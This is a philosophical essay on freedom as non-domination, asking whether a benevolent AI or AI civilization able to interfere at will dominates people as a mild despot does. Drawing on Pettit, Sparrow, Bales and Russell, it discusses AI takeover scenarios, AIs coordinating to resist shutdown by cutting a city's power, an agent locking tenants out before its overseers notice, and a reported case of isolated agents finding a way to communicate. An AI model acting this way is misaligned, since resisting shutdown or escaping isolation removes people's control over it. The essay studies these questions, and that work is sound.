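# Freedom as non-domination: is rule by an AI a different wrong from rule by a human tyrant?

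## What is freedom as non-domination?

Freedom as non-domination is the idea that people are politically free when no agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. An agent with that power dominates them even if it never uses it. This idea is central to republicanism, a school of political philosophy that draws on the Roman republic and is unrelated to the American party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, republicanism's modern revival owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner, who reinterpreted the old texts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who built a present-day theory from them.

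Suppose a human despot rules a country of ten million people. He commands the army and picks the judges, and nobody can remove him or overturn his orders. Now suppose the same people live instead under an AI civilization, meaning a large population of AI systems that together hold more power than humanity and are not answerable to it. To keep the comparison fair, assume that both rulers are mild. People say what they like, marry whom they like, move house when they like and complain about the government, and daily life in the two countries would look much the same to a visitor. Whether people in either country are free depends on what freedom is, and the two leading accounts of freedom imply different answers.

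### The kindly master

The more familiar view is that freedom is the absence of interference. Isaiah Berlin gave this view its classic form in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He described negative freedom as being able to "act unobstructed by others" (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). Berlin thought of options as doors, and he wanted every door open, including the ones a person will never try. As Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Berlin included those doors because he rejected Thomas Hobbes's view that only a block on what someone actually wants to do takes away their freedom. On Hobbes's view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

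By Berlin's standard both countries do well. The doors are open, and his official view requires nothing more.

Republicans think this leaves out the ruler. Their favourite example is Roman. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit described a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can outwit him and do as he likes. This benevolent master treats the slave well but could interfere at will. The Romans still counted the slave as unfree, because whatever he did, he did with his master's permission. Pettit also compares the slave to a horse on a free rein, as John Shand reported in a 2014 review of Pettit's *Just Freedom*. The horse goes where it likes, but its rider can take up the reins at any moment.

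Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, sets out the argument. Slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory that can't explain why this "lucky slave" is unfree has failed on what ought to be an easy case. Equating freedom with non-interference also has the strange implication that a kind master's slaves are freer than a brutal master's. Worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a slave who studies his master's moods and learns to stay on his good side becomes freer as he gets better at it. Berlin denied that a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, and it is hard to see why he should accept that a slave could become free by flattering his master.

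Pettit repairs Berlin's account by requiring not only that the doors be open but also that there be no doorkeeper who can shut them at his own discretion. If there is a doorkeeper, anyone who walks through a door does so because the doorkeeper lets them, and the doorkeeper is in charge. Both mild rulers are doorkeepers, at least if an AI civilization can be one.

One objection, which goes back at least to William Paley in 1785, is that talk of domination may be only a roundabout way of talking about security. On this view, having a master is bad only because he will probably interfere sooner or later, and if he won't, there is nothing to complain about. Pettit answers that the two ideas call for different remedies. Someone who only wants a low chance of interference can get it by making the master kinder, whereas a republican wants to reduce the master's power. This shows that the ideas are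 distinct, but not that a person whose master is certain to stay kind has lost anything that matters. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's case against a benevolent AI depends on the claim that such a person has.

### A capacity to interfere

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit defined domination in three clauses. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. A 1996 version, which Hamilton quotes, has "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis". Pettit's 2026 paper *Domination and Subordination* contains an example that is useful for testing these clauses. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. During an election, the worker says what she thinks, and the employer does nothing.

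On Pettit's account, an agent interferes in a choice by removing one of the options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The employer would remove an option if he locked the worker in the stockroom on the night of the rally. He would misrepresent one if he told her, falsely, that the law bars staff from attending. Firing her for speaking would replace the option of speaking and keeping her job with that of speaking and losing it. A bonus for keeping quiet isn't interference if she can turn it down, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones intact. Accidents don't count as interference either. Hamilton gives the example of a passenger who sits down on the Metro without knowing that the seat is the favourite of someone who boards several stops later.

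The employer in the example has done none of this, but he could, and for a republican that is enough for domination. Pettit counts only power that someone already has. A colleague who might buy the firm next year has no power over the worker today. He may gain some, and she should worry about that only as much as the odds justify. The employer already has power over her, whatever the odds that he'll use it. He does have to know that he can fire her, since otherwise he isn't really able to. But she can be dominated without knowing it. She may read her old contract ten years later, find that he could have sacked her for a remark, and realise that she had been less free than she thought.

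Capacity also comes in degrees. If sacking her would lead to a lawsuit or a strike, the employer has less capacity to do it, so she is freer.

### What makes power arbitrary

Parents, judges and tax inspectors can all interfere in people's lives, so the definition depends heavily on the word "arbitrary". The word means neither random nor wicked here. A slave who has learned to predict his master quite well is no freer for it, and a saint can hold arbitrary power.

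In the 1997 book, someone's power is arbitrary when it is "not forced to track" the interests of the people under it, as those people judge them. *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006), Pettit's reply to the philosopher Christopher McMahon, stresses the word "forced". An employer might serve his worker's interests for thirty years because he is a decent man, and his power over her would still be just as arbitrary. The interests that count are the ones she is ready to avow. If he fires her for her own good and over her objections, he can't defend himself by showing that he was right about what was good for her. Pettit's model of non-arbitrary interference is the crew of Ulysses, who keep him bound to the mast because he ordered them to.

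Pettit insists that whether power is arbitrary is a question of fact. People with very different morals should be able to agree on where there is domination, even if they disagree about how bad it is. His reason is that if "arbitrary" meant "unjust", every complaint about injustice would become a complaint about freedom, and the word would no longer mean anything specific.

By the time of his 2012 book, *On the People's Terms*, Pettit preferred to speak of uncontrolled power, meaning power that the people subject to it do not control. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to hand them back on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions and has to answer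 to her for how he does it.

"Arbitrary" and "uncontrolled" power are the same in most cases, and the encyclopedia treats the move from the first term to the second as a change of wording. But the two terms can seem to give different results. Suppose that an outside inspector, whom the workers didn't choose and can't dismiss, forces every employer to respect the interests that workers say they have. An employer then no longer dominates his workers by the 1997 wording, because he is forced to track their interests, but he still seems to by the 2012 wording, because the control over him isn't theirs. The inspector, whom nobody forces to do anything, is a problem on either wording. The difference between the wordings would matter a good deal if someone proposed to restrain the AI civilization by setting a second AI to watch over it.

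Frank Lovett, another leading republican, has offered a third reading, which is a more serious departure. On his procedural account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes, power stops being arbitrary once it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that everyone concerned knows about. The people under the power needn't have written the rules or be able to change them. In Lovett's test case, a single group holds most of the power in a society. The others can't challenge it, so they ask it only to write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. The group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thought this reduces domination. He even said that Jim Crow or apartheid might have ceased to be systems of domination if their officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though both would have remained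 oppressive for other reasons.

In the workplace example, the firm might post a rule that it will dismiss anyone who criticises the government in public, and an independent tribunal might ensure that it dismisses nobody else. On Lovett's reading, the firm's power over a worker's speech would then no longer be arbitrary, because it wouldn't depend on the employer's moods. On Pettit's reading, it would still be arbitrary, because she had no hand in the rule and can't get it changed. Lovett's reading has some merit, since workers gain from knowing what they can be dismissed for, and a rule that forbids a bully some punishments reduces his power even if it allows others. Still, a neat definition doesn't seem a good enough reason to say that this worker has no complaint about her freedom. Many republicans prefer the democratic reading, on which arbitrary power is power that the people subject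 to it cannot effectively check.

The choice between the procedural and democratic readings matters more for the AI civilization than for the despot. Despots apply their decrees inconsistently because they are moody and forgetful, whereas a population of AI systems might publish a legal code and apply it to ten million people without a lapse. That alone wouldn't satisfy Lovett's standard, which requires constraints that hold up when circumstances change, because a code doesn't constrain a ruler who can rewrite it at will. But if something did hold the AI civilization to its code, its rule would not be domination on the procedural reading, though it still would be on the democratic reading as long as the people had no say.

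### Which choices, and how much protection

Critics have argued that domination, as republicans define it, is everywhere and therefore hardly worth complaining about. For example, anyone who gets to a café first can take the last table, and nobody controls whether they do. Similarly, persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings. The words "certain choices" in the definition are meant to meet this objection. Pettit allows that domination of any choice may be bad to some extent, but he holds that it is clearly objectionable only when the power reaches a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a society, such as speech, movement and association, and that each person should enjoy securely.

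In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit sets two conditions for including a choice on the list. The first is that everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. The second is that it must keep its appeal when many people exercise it, which rules out addressing an assembly whenever one likes, because nobody enjoys a meeting where everyone is talking. The list also varies with a society's culture and technology, so a citizen of ancient Rome would have had a rather different one. Any modern list includes the worker's speech at election time, but nothing on it is threatened by her employer's control over the colour of the office mugs.

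This answers the café example. The smooth talker is a harder case, because looking after one's own savings is surely a basic liberty. The republican has to reply that fraud law and the disgrace swindlers face together deter him enough from using his power.

Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge whether people have enough freedom. They pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power. Because the test concerns good reasons rather than courage, a timid man who cringes before harmless neighbours passes, while a defiant slave who stares down his master fails. The test doesn't require equal wealth, or perfect legal protection if social norms are clearly enough to keep the powerful from bullying others.

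Two of Mounk's memories illustrate the test. At Cambridge, the fellows ate at a raised table and kept the lawns to themselves, yet as an eighteen-year-old he could sit across from them and tell them they were wrong. At the German theatre where he later worked, everyone drank beer together and used the informal form of address, but he felt he couldn't contradict the director about football because he thought it would go badly for him. By this account, the theatre was the less free place, despite its friendliness.

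The worker in Pettit's example is in the theatre. She meets her employer in the corridor the morning after her speech and he smiles at her. She has good reason to be relieved, and good reason to laugh at his next joke. (Niko Kolodny, the republicans' most thorough recent critic, thinks the real complaint in such cases is about ranking below another person, which he calls subordination.)

### Private masters, states and laws

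The employer is a private party, as are most of the masters in republican examples, such as husbands under old marriage law, slave owners and creditors. Roman republicans called this kind of domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. The standard remedy for private domination is law. A statute against dismissal for political speech interferes with the employer by taking away one of his options. For Jeremy Bentham and others who equate freedom with non-interference, every such law takes away some liberty, though it may protect more than it takes away. For republicans, the worker becomes freer on the day the statute takes effect, even if her employer would never have fired her. The employer loses no freedom in the republican sense, provided that the people under the law control the state that made it.

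A state strong enough to restrain every employer can also do as it likes with the employees. The American colonists faced this problem in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Pettit, talking to Mounk, compared Parliament to a boss who is for the moment "a kindly boss". Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that a power that can compel people to pay one penny can also take their last.

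A state can avoid dominating its citizens as Bob avoids dominating Andrea, by interfering under their control. But no single citizen holds the state to her own instructions, so Pettit sets a somewhat different standard for it. A private person who interferes with the worker must be under pressure to follow her interests in particular, whereas the state must be under pressure to follow the interests that citizens share and are ready to avow. Whether any real people could exert that pressure safely is disputed. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that citizens with the power to resist their government would also have the power to dominate any individual among them.

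Elections are one form of control, but republicans put at least as much weight on contestation, people's effective power to challenge a ruler's decisions and have them changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires officials who must give reasons in public, an equal opportunity for everyone to object, and an impartial forum to hear objections. Contestation can also work on a small scale. When Pettit began teaching in America, he was shocked by the power he had over his students, and he told them that if they ever felt he had treated them unfairly, the matter would go to an independent examiner. By his own standard, this promise helped them only if they could have made him keep it.

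A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail by rules that are public, stable and entirely non-arbitrary, and most people would not want to live there. So even convinced republicans have reason to care about non-interference as well as non-domination, but they have not settled how much it matters.

Either of the two mild rulers could issue the statute that protects the worker. The AI civilization might well enforce it better than any human labour inspectorate, in every workplace in the country, until no employer had any power over what his staff said. The worker could then look her employer in the eye. But she would still be speaking with the permission of the ruler that had protected her, and if it changed its mind, assuming an AI civilization has a mind, she would have no court to turn to.

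## Can an AI, or a civilization of AIs, dominate anyone?

Republicans deny that a storm dominates an islander, even if it keeps her indoors for a week more effectively than any policeman could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination explains that weather and disease threaten people however others treat them, whereas a complaint of domination is a complaint against somebody. The islander doesn't need the weather's permission to go out on a calm day, and she would gain nothing by trying to please it.

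Republicans hold that states and companies can dominate people, even though a company isn't a person in the ordinary sense. The encyclopedia describes a complaint against "other people", which would exclude every AI if read strictly, but republicans require an agent, something with a will on which others can depend. A company is made up of people and an AI isn't, so an AI would have to qualify as an agent in its own right.

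### Agency and knowledge

In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent to the extent that it can reliably, though not always, achieve some goal as its surroundings change, guided by its representations of those surroundings. A river flows round a fallen tree and still reaches the sea, but it doesn't register the tree. A commuter who hears that the bridge is closed takes the tunnel because she has registered the closure and wants to get to work.

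Besides being an agent, a dominator must know that it has the power, as the employer had to know that he could fire his worker. A caretaker might have a key that opens every flat in the building but believe it opens only the boiler room. He has what Pettit calls the material power to walk in on the tenants, but he can't decide to use it, so he doesn't yet dominate them.

Kolodny objects that a powerful party's ignorance is hardly an external constraint on it, and that the party will probably learn the truth anyway. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant. He accepts the second but says it shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun. That seems right about the caretaker, but it should give the tenants little comfort, because he could learn the truth by trying the key once.

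### Four machines

A thermostat registers the temperature and keeps a room at twenty degrees, so Pettit's definition, read literally, makes it a very modest agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has enough of them to count as a low-grade agent, while a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any. The thermostat is closer to the light switch. Even if it counts as an agent, it fails the awareness condition, because nothing in it represents the tenant or her choices. If she is cold because the landlord has locked the dial at twelve degrees, her complaint is against the landlord.

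A bank's scoring algorithm can do the tenant far more harm than a thermostat can, but it is, if anything, less of an agent. It estimates risk from an application and then does nothing to bring about a result. Chai and Railton point out that this is why people don't usually count systems that only predict or classify as agents. Whether the tenant gets her loan depends on what the bank does with the score.

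It is harder to say whether software dominates anyone when it acts on its own scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some warehouses set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, or even dismiss them. The workers usually can't contest these decisions. The encyclopedia offers this as a possible case of mastery without a master. On Pettit's account, such a system might just qualify as an agent, since it keeps output up by tracking each worker and responding to what it finds. But the program could work by lowering one number when another drops, without representing the worker as someone with choices it could take away. If so, the workers' master is the company that installed it.

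A present-day AI agent is a system built on a large language model and given a goal and the means to act on it. Suppose a property company puts one in charge of two hundred flats. It controls the door locks and decides whose lease to renew, and its instructions are to keep the rent coming in. As Chai and Railton observe, humans still set the end goals of most such systems, which then choose their own sub-goals and plans. Pettit's definition places no condition on where an agent's goals come from, so a goal set by humans doesn't disqualify it. (Whether an AI would still have a will if its makers had permanently fixed its motives is a harder question.) If a tenant complains about the company to a newspaper, the agent can work out that it could refuse to renew her lease, and it can use this fact in its plans. So it satisfies both of Pettit's conditions. But it may lack the ability to act at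 will, because the company can overrule it or switch it off.

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, would satisfy the conditions more easily than the despot does. It could pursue its goals in a wider range of circumstances than he could, and it would probably understand better than people did what it could do to them. The caretaker might not learn of his power for years if he never tried his key, but a superintelligence would be unlikely to stay ignorant of its own power for long.

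### Whether the master must be conscious

None of this requires the AI to feel anything. Pettit defines an agent by what it can do and how its representations guide it, and he applies the definition to town councils, which presumably have no experiences beyond those of their members. He requires awareness because an agent can't use a power it doesn't know it has. A system can meet that condition without being conscious, as long as it has information about its power that it can draw on when it plans.

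In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales discusses a more demanding objection, that nothing can really have goals unless it "gives a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, and that giving a damn takes a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might meet this requirement, and that a weaker kind of goal-directedness may be all that matters for worries about AI power.

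The second reply seems to me the stronger one for republicans.

 The tenant's position is the same whether or not the system that controls her lock feels anything. Someone might answer that without feeling there is no will here, only a mechanism, and that she is back with the islander and the storm. But a storm doesn't respond to what the islander says. The system might lock the tenant out because she talked to a newspaper and leave her alone if she kept quiet, and that gives her a reason to watch her words. (Kolodny's complaint about ranking below another is different, because he thinks that only natural persons can subordinate anyone.)

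### Whose power it is

When an AI is only a tool, its owner dominates through it. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, gives the example of a bank's loan algorithm. Maas starts from the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi's analysis of dependence, in which if one agent needs another's action or resource to reach a goal, the other has power over it. The loan applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give. She also depends on the developers, who choose the data and decide what rate of error is acceptable. No single programmer has much power over her, but together the people who build and run the system do. Maas argues that nobody can properly hold them to account, because the system's workings are opaque and it learns behaviour that its designers didn't specify. Superior power without accountability creates the potential for domination. That potential is greater if there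 is only one bank in town, and smaller if someone at the bank has to answer for every decision.

If the first step relies only on dependence, it counts too many relationships as domination. A man who wants to marry a particular woman depends on her consent, but she doesn't dominate him by being free to refuse. Maas gives a better example, the Dutch childcare benefits system, which was likely to flag people with a non-Dutch nationality as fraud risks. A family that loses a benefit it is entitled to loses an option it already had, which is interference in the republican sense.

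The second step is also awkward, because if the developers can't predict what their system will do, it is odd to say that the applicant is at the mercy of their will. I think Maas's conclusion still holds, though. A man who keeps a badly trained dog beside a footpath can't predict which walkers it will bite, but he decides whether they have to pass it, and the developers have the same kind of power over whether applicants are exposed to their system.

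 The bank and its developers likewise decide where to use the system, and whether to keep using it once it has gone wrong.

Maas is less clear about whether the system itself dominates. Maas's dissertation, *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), describes a relation of arbitrary power between the AI and the person subject to it. Maas counts an algorithmic system as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with, but then calls it shorthand to say that technology dominates. The shorthand reading is more plausible for systems of this kind, since a vending machine also changes state depending on which buttons a customer presses.

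An AI could dominate people on its own account if, in the example of the two hundred flats, the property company went bankrupt and nobody took over, but the agent carried on collecting rent, paying for its own computing and deciding who may stay. No human would stand behind the agent any more, but the tenants would still be dominated because they could live there only with its permission. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers this kind of case on the scale of all humanity.

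Before the bankruptcy, the tenants may have had two masters, depending on what the company and its agent could each do without the other's permission. If a manager reviews every decision before it takes effect, the agent can't interfere at will, and only the company dominates. If the manager only reads a report at the end of the month, the agent can lock a tenant out for three weeks before the manager finds out. The tenant then has reason to fear both the agent and the company, much as a slave had reason to fear both the overseer and the owner who could dismiss him. The agent holds more of the power when the company is less able to overrule it.

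### Being powerful and having power over people

An AI could be immensely powerful and dominate nobody. Predictions that AI systems will seek power concern *power-to*, the ability to get things done, which money and technology provide. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains it, and so do the patients. Only *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, has to involve a loss of power for someone else, and even that loss doesn't always harm them. A basketball coach, for example, has power over a team that has agreed to the training. Bales therefore warns against arguing that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss, since this argument uses "power" in both senses.

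Bales distinguishes three things humans might suffer if AI systems became powerful. *Domination* is illegitimate power-over, *incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization. One can occur without another. Under a mild AI ruler, people might live very well and still be dominated. In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy but leave the Earth to humans, who have weapons that could do them serious damage. Humanity would then have no say in most of what civilization did. But if the weapons really deterred the AIs, the AIs couldn't interfere on Earth at will, so a republican could call the people there disenfranchised and still fairly free.

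Pettit's definition of domination covers more than Bales's. An AI that could take all the farmland in a region would not need to give the farmers orders. Bales treats such a seizure as a way to incapacitate people without having direct power over anyone. For Pettit, taking the land would remove the farmers' options, so an AI that knew it could do this at will would already dominate them.

Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would have the potential to dominate if they were capable and numerous enough and ran the main military and economic systems, unless they built institutions that limited what any of them could do to humans. Bales spends more time on whether they would use their power, which depends on their capabilities falling in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Weak AIs couldn't control people, and very strong ones might not bother, since they would have little use for human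 labour and little to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, trade might serve them better than force. These points make interference seem less likely, but they don't reduce domination, since the AIs with the least reason to interfere would also be the most able to.

### When many AIs make one master

An AI civilization has many members, and a group isn't automatically an agent. The political theorist Keith Dowding pointed out that some coalition of other people could always stop any given person from doing what she wants. If that were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated.

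Pettit replies that domination requires an existing agent who could interfere, and that the mere possibility of such an agent coming to exist is not enough. This is the difference between the worker's employer and the colleague who might buy the firm next year. The students in a lecture hall could drive the professor out if they all stood up at once, but no student has reason to expect the rest to follow, so they are not an agent that can dominate anyone. Pettit contrasts this with a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a newcomer even before anyone speaks, because each knows that the others will back him if he tells the newcomer to get out.

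A group can become an agent in two ways. A *plan-making* body forms judgments about whatever situation it meets and decides what to do. Pettit's example is a local council that tries to reduce dangers to the public, wherever they arise. A *plan-taking* team has a ready response to each of a limited number of situations. The lifesavers the council hires are such a team, since they know what to do about a rip current or a swimmer with cramp. In both kinds of group, the members know that they share a goal, and each will do their part if they expect the others to. The lifesavers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. In earlier work Pettit denied that plan-taking teams have a will, because he held that a will has to operate over an open range of circumstances, but he sets that restriction aside in the 2026 paper.

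Dropping it makes a difference for AI. An AI civilization with a governing council would be a plan-making body, and it could dominate people as a state can. A civilization without a government might still have a standing arrangement that if humans tried to shut down any AI, the others would cut off the city's electricity. If every AI knew that the rest would join in, they would be a plan-taking team with power over the city. Without such an arrangement, millions of AIs might work for different owners and have no reason to count on one another. Together they could overwhelm humanity, but there would be no collective agent that could decide to, so humanity would be in danger but would not yet have a common master.

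The degree of danger depends on how easily the AIs could combine. Bales thinks this depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer them as allies, and whether they can make agreements with one another more easily than with us. Copies of a single model might have a further advantage, since each could predict the others' actions by considering what it would do itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and together achieved things that none could have done alone.

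So a population might acquire a common AI master overnight, merely because the AIs had begun to expect something of each other. A human despot's power depends on expectations too. He can't coerce ten million people alone, and each soldier obeys him partly because he expects the other soldiers to obey. If they all stopped expecting this, the despot would lose his power.

Pettit's distinction also counts against Maas's most sweeping claim, that weak regulation lets "potential successful innovators" release what they like and so dominate everyone in a digital society. Some AI companies already have this kind of power, but an innovator who hasn't invented anything yet doesn't. Such an innovator is a risk, like the students who might one day riot.

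Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to look for a dominator. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension, which distinguishes it from the merely opportunistic power of a mugger in a park. On structural views, laws and social norms can dominate people even when no particular person can. Such views might fit a world in which countless AIs, each with a modest goal, together left humans little room to live as they chose, though none intended it. Pettit and Lovett would call this a grave misfortune, and perhaps an injustice that the state should correct, but they wouldn't call it domination unless some agent had the power to interfere. An advantage of their view is that people can use it to identify whose power they need to check.

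Several AIs can each dominate the same person without acting together. A woman might depend on one for her lease, another for her medical treatment and a third for her job, and each might be able to ruin her on its own. These AIs would be separate masters, and would not become a single ruler until they could count on one another.

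## Does a benevolent AI that could interfere at will still dominate?

Suppose that a single AI, or a group of AIs that can all count on one another, wishes people nothing but good. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought this was roughly the best humanity could hope for if it lost control of its computers. In an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that people would survive at the computers' sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has even said that people want to be "the family pet" (reported in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*).

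The Friendly AI problem is the task of keeping a superintelligence well disposed to people. Sparrow argues that solving it would still leave humanity unfree, because people would have a master, even if a kind one.

### The argument step by step

Sparrow writes in continuous prose, but his argument has roughly this structure:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
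2. So if it is friendly, the only thing that keeps it from interfering against people's wishes is that it doesn't want to.
3. An agent dominates people if it has a power to interfere in their choices that they cannot check, whether or not it uses the power.
4. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity.
5. People who have a master are unfree, however well he treats them.
6. So humanity would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence.
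7. Freedom matters enough to give people a strong reason not to create a master for themselves.
8. So people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence.

Steps 3 and 5 come from Pettit's theory of freedom, and anyone who thinks freedom is just the absence of interference will reject them. Step 1 comes from writers on superintelligence such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" in their literature and doesn't defend it himself. He admits that he struggles to judge whether anyone will ever build such a machine. He claims that if the people who worry about superintelligence are right about its power, they are wrong to think friendliness would be enough.

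That premise is awkward for those people to give up, because they want a superintelligence to be friendly for the reason that they doubt anyone could restrain an unfriendly one. If engineers could always stop a superintelligence, its motives would matter much less.

Minsky gave a reason to doubt human control even if the machine never outwits anybody. He told Darrach that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defends it would be like cutting off the country's food supply. People who depend on their ruler that much may not dare to use the off switch, even if it works.

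The comparison with pets makes the argument vivid, but it suggests more than the premises contain. A dog's owner decides what it eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies. A friendly superintelligence might leave people to run their own schools, courts and hospitals, and few would say those people lived like pets. Sparrow's premises would still apply to it, but they also apply to the subjects of a mild human despot, who aren't his pets either. MacRae notes in *Does domination require unequal power?* that the benevolent despot is a paradigm case of domination, along with the kindly master and the decent husband in a patriarchal society.

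### A ruler who means well

An obvious reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

Suppose a man wants to sell his farm and buy a fishing boat, but a kindly despot judges that he will be miserable at sea and forbids the sale. The despot may well be right, but that doesn't excuse him, just as it wouldn't excuse an employer who fired a worker for her own good. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls this sort of paternalism "an exemplar of domination".

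An AI would probably judge better than the despot. It might have the man's medical history and the accounts of every fishing boat on the coast, and be right about such things ninety-nine times in a hundred. That would give the farmer an excellent reason to ask its advice, but no more control over what it did with his farm. Accuracy isn't enough to end domination, because a despot who hired better advisers would still dominate his subjects.

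### Hostage to reason

Sparrow concedes some merit to the objection that the AI might ask people what they wanted before it acted. An AI planning a reservoir, for example, could listen to ten million people's views on the plan and explain its decision to each of them in terms they can follow, which would be more thorough than any consultation a human government has ever held.

Sparrow's standard, which he takes from Pettit's account of contestation, is that power must be "hostage to reason". He thinks this requires a ruler to justify its decisions in terms that people accept, and something to stop the ruler if they aren't convinced. The ultimate check, for Sparrow, is people's ability to overthrow the ruler. The AI with the reservoir justifies its decisions better than any parliament does, but if people reject its reasons, it will drop the plan only if it chooses to.

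A human despot could be just as attentive. He might have heard petitions every Friday for twenty years and granted every reasonable one. His petitioners have real influence, but only because he listens, and they have no recourse if he stops. The argument so far applies equally to an AI.

A more promising reply is that the AI might carry out people's decisions and make none of its own. In an essay for the *New York Times*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposed building machines whose only aim is to achieve human objectives. The machines would be uncertain what those objectives were, so they would defer to people, ask permission when appropriate, accept correction and allow people to switch them off. Sparrow describes such an AI as an executive that leaves legislating to humans.

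This looks like the arrangement between Andrea and Bob, in which Bob withholds the keys to her alcohol cupboard on her instructions. But Andrea controls Bob partly because she could call a locksmith or the police if he never gave the keys back. People would have no such recourse against a superintelligence. If it obeys only because it wants to, it resembles a despot who has sworn to abdicate whenever the people ask, but whose army would still follow him if he broke his word.

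The crucial question about Russell's machine is therefore whether the off switch would work against its will. If it would, people have a check on the machine, and Sparrow's first premise is false of it. If the switch works only because the machine allows it, his argument stands. (Sparrow deals separately with a machine that could never want to refuse.)

Sparrow's view requires that people be able to remove their ruler, but not that they be able to win an uprising. An election that the government can't cancel or ignore is enough, since it puts the government out of office whatever the government wants. This answers the objection that Sparrow asks too much because few citizens of a democracy could defeat their own army, and it would be odd to call them slaves for that reason.

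Simpson raises a more serious objection, that a people strong enough to resist its government could also dominate any individual. Sparrow needs an answer to it, because if nobody can have republican freedom, an AI can't take it away. Pettit answers that the people check their government as a plan-taking team. They have ready plans for voting it out, challenging it in court and protesting in the streets, but none for picking on one particular citizen. Similarly, drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists.

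Kolodny replies that the people need only stop checking the state, and it will persecute for them. For Pettit, having a plan for checking the state doesn't give the people a plan for ceasing to check it. That is convincing for a citizen chosen at random but less so for a hated minority, since a party could offer voters a plan against that minority at the next election. Pettit would call this only a danger of future domination. The minority may not find that reassuring, but their enemies would still have to organise and win, whereas a superintelligence could act against anyone as soon as it wished.

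### Would people learn to please it?

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, and says that looking into an AI's CCTV cameras won't reassure people that they are its equals. He expects people to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to the humans who feed them, to reduce the chance that it will turn on them. They might live in fear, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI would respond.

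Sparrow thinks people would fail the test because they wouldn't be the AI's equals. But the test doesn't require equal ability. A patient can look a brilliant surgeon in the eye if the surgeon can't operate without her consent. If people couldn't look a superintelligence in the eye, it would be because of its unchecked power, which Sparrow has already assumed.

His prediction about pandering is also less certain than he suggests. Courtiers flatter a human despot because he enjoys it and because his mood may change. A friendly AI might treat flatterers and critics alike, and if people knew this, they would have little reason to fawn. But a despot sees little of what his subjects do, so they can complain at home. An AI with cameras everywhere could watch them there too, and anyone who doubted its goodwill would have to be careful all day. The pressure to please might therefore be weaker under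 an AI than under a despot, or much stronger, depending on how sure people were that the AI would stay friendly.

This matters because pandering is mostly a response to the chance that the AI will interfere, and for Pettit the AI's power to interfere is a separate ground for concern. Sparrow treats the eyeball test as a guide to whether people feel dominated, and assumes their feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version depends on whether people have good reason for fear, so people who had just stopped thinking about the AI wouldn't pass. But it is hard to say how much reason for fear remains when the AI is almost certain to stay kind. Pettit thinks people have every reason to worry about its power even then, though he expects them to worry more as the danger grows.

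### An AI that never interferes

By Sparrow's argument, an AI that could rearrange people's affairs at will dominates them even if it leaves them alone for a thousand years. It would still dominate them if it disliked having that power. Pettit takes the same view of husbands and employers who wish the law hadn't given them power over their wives and employees. A despot who retires still dominates his subjects if the army would obey him.

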